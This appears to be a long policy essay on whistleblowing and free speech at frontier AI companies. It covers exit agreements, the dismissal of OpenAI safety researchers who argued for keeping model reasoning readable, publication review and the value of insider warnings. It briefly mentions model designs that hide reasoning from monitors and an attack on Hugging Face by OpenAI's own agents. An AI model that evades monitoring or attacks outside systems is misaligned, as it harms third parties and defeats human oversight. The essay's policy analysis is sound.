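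The agreement seems to have had some effect, judging by what people said before and after the release. Piper wrote in her first article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that nobody who had worked at OpenAI was talking. This was not quite true, but two of the exceptions seem not to have been bound by the agreement. Geoffrey Irving, who had posted about the company during its board crisis in November 2023, says he never signed it, and Kokotajlo had refused to. After the release, named people criticized the company much more often. In 2025, twelve former employees filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, according to Business Today's *Ex-OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's legal bid*. They argued that the plan would violate the company's mission if it took control away from the non-profit.

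But other things changed besides the release. OpenAI's leading safety researchers had just resigned, its restructuring gave people something new to object to, and journalists had become far more interested in what former staff thought. The agreement probably kept some people quiet, but there's no good way to tell how many.

Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that private information made him confident the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that its standard severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States had included non-disparagement terms. He said that the company had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since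 June 1. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised a safety concern.

Anthropic's arrangement was less coercive, because an employee who turned down severance pay gave up a new benefit rather than something she already owned. Outsiders still faced much the same problem. Someone who left in June 2023 said they were never offered such an agreement, and a current employee denied being under one, but outsiders could not learn anything from either statement about the people who said nothing.

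### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute over Google DeepMind's British contracts began on October 21, 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it forbade any criticism forever and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had formally complained about it in September, without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

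Liguori's interview led colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Those who had forgotten or never noticed it can hardly have been keeping quiet because of it. The publicity may even have made the clause a stronger deterrent for a while, because more people were aware of it.

Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". On October 30 a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce it against people who left. A spokesperson then said that Google had updated its terms for new hires so that the ban would end when they left. NDTV reports that Google also said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Existing contracts did not change, and staff want Google to remove the clause from them.

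They have good reason to want this. The executive's promise covers people who have left, so it doesn't protect anyone who still works at DeepMind. An internal message is also weaker than a change to the contract. English courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone has relied on, but a former employee might have to go to court to find out whether the promise to her would be enforced.

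In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids the clause wherever it would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to somebody's health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs. A danger can count even if nobody has broken the law, so the British statute covers some cases that California's general whistleblower law doesn't.

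Going to a newspaper is harder. She must normally have told her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. She must also not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances.

Google's clause is therefore void for some statements and may be valid for others. A researcher who reveals that a dangerous model failed its safety tests might well have protection. One who says that DeepMind's leaders have abandoned their principles is giving an opinion, and section 43J probably won't help her. Liguori's case is less clear, because Google's military contracts may be lawful, but she could argue that they endanger somebody.

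One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban, and thought that if it couldn't, the ban's purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A void clause can easily intimidate people, whatever Google intended. Suppose a former employee thinks there is a 5% chance that Google will sue her if she speaks out, and that she would win but be left with £40,000 in legal fees she couldn't recover. Her expected loss is £2,000. That isn't a lot of money, but she gets nothing in return, because her warning benefits other people.

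Some evidence suggests that unenforceable terms change behaviour. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara studied about 11,500 American workers, some of whom had signed non-compete clauses, which forbid them to join a rival. Workers who had signed were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states where courts don't enforce such clauses, and they often gave the clause as a reason for turning down an offer. Their beliefs about whether the employer would sue strongly influenced their behaviour. Changing jobs isn't the same as criticising an employer, and people who sign these clauses may differ from those who don't. Still, someone who wants to warn the public has much less to gain by ignoring an unenforceable clause than someone offered a better job, so such clauses may deter speech even more.

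### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's old exit agreement is no longer standard, but a company can also deter people from speaking by dismissing their colleagues. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

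All three had worked on keeping the reasoning of AI models visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Balesni, Korbak and Wang argued in a paper, led by the first two, that developers should keep this reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026 staff at several AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also helped review the Hugging Face attack, wrote a proposal that companies avoid these designs. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal and were circulating it inside OpenAI.

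On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

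Neither side seems to dispute any of this. They disagree about why it happened.

| Issue | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had worked with outside safety experts and warned about designs that are harder to monitor | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and did so more than once |
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
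| Signal | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution | Staff weren't approved to use Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |
| Explanation | OpenAI gave them nothing in writing | Employment matters are generally private |

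All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the researchers that the whole industry has to commit to keeping models monitorable.

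OpenAI's account is plausible. Somebody had apparently leaked details of a model's design, the sort of secret that even the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted to protect. The company had other reasons to worry about spying, since the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging its meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Many employees who publicly call for slower AI development still work at OpenAI.

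The researchers' account is plausible too. OpenAI dismissed three people who had been pressing for the same thing, and has never said what any of them disclosed. The reason it gave Wang had nothing to do with the leak or METR, so it is odd that she lost her job at the same time as the others. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because they might have either cleared or incriminated the researchers. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni himself has wondered whether it was "just a badly executed investigation".

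Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes how the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. They had both worked on its superalignment team. Safety staff have more reason than most colleagues to talk to outside experts, so a strict rule against leaks would affect them more even if managers applied it fairly. The dismissals therefore don't by themselves show that OpenAI targets safety staff.

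The effect on people who still work at OpenAI depends more on what they believe the three did than on what the three actually did. An employee who knows that the company dismissed someone for giving an outsider the design of a model can avoid doing that and still criticise the company's safety plans. But if she has heard only that three people "mishandled sensitive information", she may stop talking to outsiders altogether. OpenAI could reduce this fear by saying in general terms which rules the three broke, without revealing any secrets.

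Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and frightened people are more likely than others to tell him how they feel. But he was in close contact with them, and at least some staff have very likely become more careful. He wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with outside auditors.

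Anthropic has since tried to set some rules. In October it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, and told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model design. Employees now have a better idea of what they may say, but the rule would stop them from explaining the problem that worried the three researchers, a design that makes a model harder to monitor.

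Politicians took up the case quickly. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain the company's pause on new models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

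OpenAI has not used the dismissed researchers' case as a reason to stop working with outside evaluators, as they had feared it would. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

The terms limit what the public can learn from staff, however. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and describe how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against an assessor publishing office gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish information that only an employee can supply,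 such as what a manager said when a test went badly. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is really going on.

### Publication review

Staff who don't think of themselves as whistleblowers may still be unable to publish what they want. Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that studied how the company and society should prepare for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years there, he wrote that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he made them from outside, since they often dismiss such warnings from the industry as hype.

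Brundage's complaint seems more credible because it was moderate and he wasn't objecting to review in general. He accepted in his announcement that companies can reasonably set some limits, and said he had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's rules. Altman commented on a draft of the announcement, and OpenAI offered to fund Brundage's later work, though he hesitated because the funding might compromise his independence.

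Kokotajlo was harsher in an interview with Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate. He had left four months before the interview, so he may not have known the latest rules. A spokesperson replied that rigorous debate about risks was crucial, but didn't address the complaint about lobbyists.

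WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI that September, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research.

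The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind required a six-month wait before publishing papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. One employee said the company had stopped research showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. A person close to DeepMind denied a separate claim that the company had blocked a paper on security flaws in ChatGPT, and said it routinely published such work.

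The argument about racing gives a fair reason to delay a paper that would help competitors build stronger models, but not to suppress a finding that a company's own product is less safe than someone else's. These reports depend heavily on unnamed staff, and a researcher whose paper is turned down may blame lawyers when the paper was weak. OpenAI does publish a lot of safety research, including work on how well people can monitor its models.

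Publication review can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten reassuring studies of a risk and ten worrying ones, and reviewers block five of the worrying ones. Readers then see ten reassuring studies and five worrying ones, so two thirds of the evidence looks reassuring when only half of it is. Because the company's staff appear to publish freely, readers have no reason to suspect that anyone is being kept quiet.

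### People who speak anyway

Insiders now say a lot in public, which counts against the claim that the restrictions work. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that reached millions of people, and his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of it. Kirsch and Liguori criticised Google despite their contracts. About a week after OpenAI dismissed them, the three researchers published their complaints. In 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, the researcher Suchir Balaji told the New York Times that the company was breaking copyright law.

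This is good evidence that the restrictions don't stop a determined person who has already left. It is weaker evidence about current staff. An employee who signs a letter alongside her own chief scientist takes a small risk, because her employer would find it awkward to punish her for agreeing with him. The letter was also about the whole industry, which is a safer subject than a particular decision by her own managers.

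Removing a non-disparagement clause does little to let former employees disclose internal details. OpenAI's old release also covered proprietary information, which it defined broadly enough to include staffing, practices and operational procedures, and the confidentiality agreement that employees sign when they join remained in full force. Without the non-disparagement clause, a former employee could call OpenAI reckless but still couldn't lawfully tell the public that her team had asked for ten testers and got two.

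People who speak openly are also unlikely to be typical employees. Resigning in protest is easier for someone with savings, a strong reputation and the right to stay in the country. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer may have seen just as much, but she has none of these.

People may also stay quiet for reasons other than fear. Hilton thought that most former OpenAI staff did not want to criticise the company or be associated with a controversy. Many employees presumably think that their company is behaving well. Outsiders cannot tell how many more people would have spoken if they had felt free to. If there are twenty public critics, another five people could be holding back, or another five hundred.

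### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey could reach some of the people who stay silent. Few surveys of AI company staff have been published, and the existing figures mostly measure other things. Anthropic asked 18 people to judge what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show how many people supported a proposal, but people who disagreed or were afraid to sign had no way to register that.

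Even a survey with the right question could be badly wrong, because people choose whether to answer. Suppose that 400 of a company's 1,000 employees, or 40%, have kept a safety concern to themselves out of fear. If the company runs the survey, these frightened employees may not trust it, and perhaps only 5% of them reply, compared with 15% of everyone else. They would then send 20 of the 110 replies, and the estimate would be 18%. If a group that supports whistleblowers runs the survey instead, the response rates might be reversed. Frightened employees would then send 60 of the 90 replies, and the estimate would be 67%.

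A higher response rate would fix this, but a larger sample wouldn't if the same sorts of people declined to answer. People are more likely to answer if a truthful reply can't get them into trouble. Researchers who study drug use and other sensitive subjects have long used a technique called randomised response to protect people who answer. Each employee tosses a coin in private. On heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and on tails, she answers honestly. About half of employees will say "yes" because of the coin. If the true share who have held back is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so a result of 65% implies that *p* is about 30%.

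No manager could tell from a "yes" whether an employee had held anything back. The coin makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points for 400 replies. Some people will still not trust it. But a company that believes its staff feel free to speak could let an outside body run such a survey every year, and publish the result and the response rate without revealing any secrets.

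## Do insiders' warnings improve decisions?

If staff at AI companies felt free to speak, outsiders would hear more warnings, some of them wrong. In the worked example on false alarms, free speech stopped being useful once staff at companies with adequate safety measures raised the alarm more than about a third of the time. Nobody has measured that rate for AI companies. Research on corporate fraud, which has gone on for much longer, gives some idea of how often insiders expose a problem and what happens when somebody listens.

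### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to find out who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that looked frivolous, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. They then searched the news coverage, about 800 articles per case. They credited whoever started the events that led to the fraud's exposure, even if someone else became famous for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

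In a 2009 manuscript of the paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 17% of the frauds. Auditors exposed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%, although finding fraud is much closer to their jobs. The figure for employees may be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who exposed frauds. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around each exposure, so investors evidently learned something they thought important.

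Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of what it recovers, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards did not increase frivolous suits. But these rewards are a share of a penalty, so an AI researcher whose company had broken no law would receive nothing.

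One result suggests that insiders matter less when the stakes are high. People with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this difference disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger settlements. Journalists and investors have good reasons to investigate a big case. This probably doesn't carry over to AI. A listed company publishes audited accounts, and traders can profit by finding problems in them. A company publishes no comparable record of a model it uses only internally, and nobody outside stands to gain by looking for the model's faults.

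*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated, most of them smaller than the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit did. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed a little under a quarter of all the frauds. Tips were fairly slow, however. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with 6 months for frauds caught by surveillance, though surveillance caught only a few per cent of the total.

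Neither study can show how often insiders are wrong. Both start from frauds that were already discovered, so they leave out employees who falsely accused their managers, as well as frauds that nobody noticed. The SEC's whistleblower programme gives a rough idea of the noise. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips.

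This ratio understates the quality of the tips, because a true tip earns an award only if it leads to a large enough penalty, and the award may come years later. Still, critics estimate that only 30 to 50 people screen the tips, so each would have to read two or three a day. An office like this can quietly discard a bad tip before it hurts anyone. Newspaper readers have no such filter, so an insider who goes to the press needs to be right more often than one who goes to an official.

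### What companies gain by listening

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, come closer to measuring whether warnings improve decisions. They analysed nearly two million internal reports by staff at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

The two professors gave the size of the effect in an earlier draft, which they summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose use of their reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five in six others. Over the next three years, the company that used its system more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in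 settlements.

Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that managers used the reports to fix problems early. If reports were mainly a sign of trouble, these companies should have faced more lawsuits. But the companies that used their reporting systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance tended to use theirs less. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. ACFE's figures have the same weakness. The typical fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report it and 17 months at those without, but the two groups surely differ in other ways.

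These results are encouraging evidence for having insiders use protected channels. They are much weaker evidence for public warnings, because the managers in the study could check a report against their own records and act on it the same day.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied individual whistleblowers to learn how a government office for AI could attract good tips. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Each case took between 90 minutes and three hours to research, using interviews and press reports where possible.

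At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, at least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the study provides little evidence about how well rewards work.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half began by telling someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Yet in the 19 cases where continuing wrongdoing had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. Some of that time must have passed before anyone noticed the wrongdoing, but slow or unwilling listeners probably account for some of the rest. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had to overcome doubts that anyone would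 act on their reports.

Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and about half damaged their careers. Similarly, 82% of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that every whistleblower in their sample got attention and that all the cases are famous. People who raised false alarms or were ignored rarely get onto lists of notable whistleblowers, so the study can't show that warnings usually lead to better decisions. The sample is also only thirty cases, so the figure for retaliation would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points even if the lists were representative.

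### Why a forecast is harder to judge than a fraud

An employee who reports fraud is describing something that has already happened. The law defines fraud, and a regulator can check the accounts against the invoices. Even then, it is hard to be certain that fraud occurred. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell deliberate fraud from gross negligence or honest mistakes in their sample of 216 companies, all of which settled before a verdict.

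A forecast of AI danger is much harder to check. Suppose one insider puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an outsider initially trusts them equally. Ten years later, everyone is still alive. The pessimist had given this outcome a 90% chance and the optimist 99%. The outsider should now put the probability that the optimist had the better estimate at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, up from 50%. She has learned almost nothing about whose estimate was better, and if AI had killed everyone, she would not have been alive to learn from it.

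A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If an employee persuades her company to delay a model and repair it, the disaster she predicted never happens, and her colleagues may remember her as an alarmist. A fraud investigator doesn't have this problem, because the loss she reports has already happened.

Most insiders who make forecasts also know facts about the present, such as how many people monitor an internal model or whether a promised test took place. Outsiders with access to the records can check these facts. Some forecasts also have early deadlines. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But the word "could" makes even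 this prediction hard to prove wrong.

### What the 2024 disclosures changed

A company or legislature that acts after a disclosure may have been about to act anyway. The disclosure is more likely to be the cause if the action came quickly, dealt with what insiders had revealed, and can't be explained by anything else that happened around then.

OpenAI's exit agreements meet all of these conditions. Within a week of the first press report, the company promised to drop the terms. Managers said they had already noticed the problem, so the company might have changed the terms eventually, but nothing else is known to have forced a change that week. Former staff regained the right to criticise the company without fear of losing their equity, which was a clear improvement.

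The effect of the June 2024 open letter is harder to assess. OpenAI later published a policy that lets staff report dangers even when no law has been broken, which is part of what the signatories wanted. But whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC about the company's agreements, and its lawyers would have had to respond to that even without the letter.

California's SB 53, which took effect 19 months after the letter, also gave some safety staff the kind of protection the signatories said was missing. Legislators were already working on the subject when the letter came out, as Scott Wiener had introduced his earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The signatories probably helped draw attention to the gap in whistleblower law, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, kept arguing for protections afterwards. But it would go too far to say they caused SB 53. The law still does not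 protect staff who take their concerns to the public.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and staff at Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

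OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, TheZvi. The company said AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do that.

The letter was useful because it showed people at rival companies that they agreed, though it revealed nothing about any model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would gain if they cooperated. A company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. Knowing that a rival's chief executive would also like to slow down doesn't solve this problem, but it makes an agreement worth proposing.

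It is less clear that the letter changed anyone's mind. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had meanwhile been meeting to discuss the attack, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast, The Irish Times reports. So the attack, which became public without a whistleblower's help, probably explains much of the support for the letter and the executives' change of tone.

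### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced in a thread on September 8 that he had left Anthropic. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but admit their fears in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

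Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the thread "highly concerning". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, which years of hearings had failed to do.

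That probably gives Coxon too much credit. International Business Times reports that Cruz and Sanders had each been working on their own legislation. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported, and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Coxon clearly gave these politicians an occasion to speak and may have made their bills more urgent. But by the end of November Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so it is too early to say that he improved any law.

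Executives also acted quickly. Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On September 12 Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the idea. Some employees had been urging their bosses to pause since Coxon's announcement, so it is plausible that he influenced the timing. But the move toward slowing down had begun earlier. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and before Coxon resigned Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

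Coxon said in an interview that the attack on Hugging Face had increased his fears, and he wrote in the thread that such warning shots had made agreements between American companies more feasible. Most likely, the summer's incidents changed what people at these companies thought, and the resignation made them more willing to say it.

The effect on other insiders is easier to trace. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic replied to Coxon publicly, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted their own warnings that week. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group to help staff hold companies to their safety commitments. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public". Outsiders learned how widespread these fears were, which they could hardly have learned from the attack.

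### Vagueness, selection and hype

On the day of the 2024 letter, Platformer complained that the signatories had offered few details and had not connected their general worries to the companies' products or decisions. The only specific complaint it found in the accompanying New York Times article was Kokotajlo's, about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in Bing, and Microsoft denied it. The obvious defense of the signatories is that their contracts forbade them to say more.

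The excuse is fair. William Saunders, another signatory, had specific things to say about OpenAI's rules for releasing dangerous models, as his later essay showed. Microsoft also had to withdraw its denial, so the one detail that outsiders could check turned out to be largely right. But even someone who accepts that the signatories couldn't say more doesn't learn from the warning which decision to change.

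Confidentiality is a weaker excuse in Coxon's case. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, objected that Coxon revealed no document or hidden incident and offered only a forecast. It also quotes Coxon as telling WIRED, when asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, "No, not yet." If the quotation is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that the race itself was irresponsible. It is also among the more useful things he said, because it was specific and did not help his case.

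In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) objects that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he went to work at the big companies, and that he then chose his moment to speak. This matters even if Coxon is right about AI, because outsiders learn nothing about a company from a warning that an employee would have issued whatever she saw there. In the earlier example, they should still put the chance that the company's safety measures are inadequate at 20%. By the same reasoning, a warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who used to be relaxed about AI. The investor Roy Bahat told the New York Times that "sober researchers" who had prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded terrified. Their alarm would be better evidence than Coxon's if someone documented which researchers had changed their minds and why.

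People who stay silent are also self-selected. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build may never apply to an AI company, and employees who stay often own a lot of equity. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and Platformer points out that their shares could be worth millions if OpenAI became a more conventional start-up. A legislator who discounts critics because of their beliefs should also discount reassurance from people with money at stake.

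Insiders also disagree with one another. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter but said he had nothing to warn about. Joshua Achiam opposed that letter but signed the one in 2026. Among company leaders, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have argued against broad slowdowns. This makes any single warning less persuasive, but it isn't a reason to stop people from speaking. If staff can't speak freely, outsiders will mistake the company's official position for the opinion of everyone who works there.

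Sceptics also suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes a company's product sound very powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, so their executives could gain from that impression. It is much harder to see how a company gains when a departing researcher calls it irresponsible. By the usual account, which Goertzel repeats, Coxon left two months before his equity vested. If so, he gave up that equity by leaving, and is unlikely to have been trying to advertise his former employer.

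Coxon may instead have been promoting a cause. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises a report by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, that a communications firm tried to book an interview for him the day after he resigned. The firm has worked for prominent AI safety advocates. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties, he reportedly replied, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. Many whistleblowers get help with the press, and there is nothing wrong with that. But if his denial was false, people would have a reason to doubt any claim that rested on his word alone.

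### What makes a warning usable

Warnings are most useful to legislators and regulators when they are specific, checkable and independent. A specific warning identifies a decision, a model or a date. A checkable one describes something that someone with access to the records could confirm or rule out. Warnings are independent if the people who give them reached their conclusions separately.

Whether warnings are independent matters more than how many people sign them. In the earlier example, outsiders start with a 20% estimate that safety is inadequate. One warning raises it to 60%, because a warning is six times as likely when safety is inadequate. A second, fully independent warning of the same quality would raise it to 90%. If the second person is only repeating what she heard from the first, the estimate should stay at 60%, however many others repeat it too.

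| Warning | Specific? | Checkable? | Independent support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Yes | Yes, from the safety board's records | Yes, Microsoft confirmed it |
| OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity | Yes | Yes, from the contracts | Yes, several former employees and the documents themselves |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked computing power | Fairly | Yes, but only by OpenAI | Some, from unnamed sources |
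| The industry needs tools to slow AI down (*Pacing the Frontier*) | No | No | Limited, since people signed a shared text |
| AI companies are gambling with our lives (Coxon) | No | Mostly not | Some, though his supporters may share his sources and assumptions |

The warnings that score well concern much smaller matters than the survival of humanity, and no one should ignore a larger danger just because it is harder to check. But an employee who fears that her company is racing can usually find a smaller fact that shows it. She might report that managers moved a launch from June to April after a rival's announcement and cancelled two safety tests to make the new date. A regulator could ask for both versions of the schedule and speak separately to the people who were going to run the tests. The employee may also think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but the regulator doesn't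 have to agree with her to order the tests.

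## What aviation and nuclear power do

Airlines and nuclear plants have spent decades working out how to get small, checkable facts from staff before a disaster happens. Serious accidents are too rare for either industry to learn enough from them alone, so both also study near misses, which staff usually see first and may have reasons to hide.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

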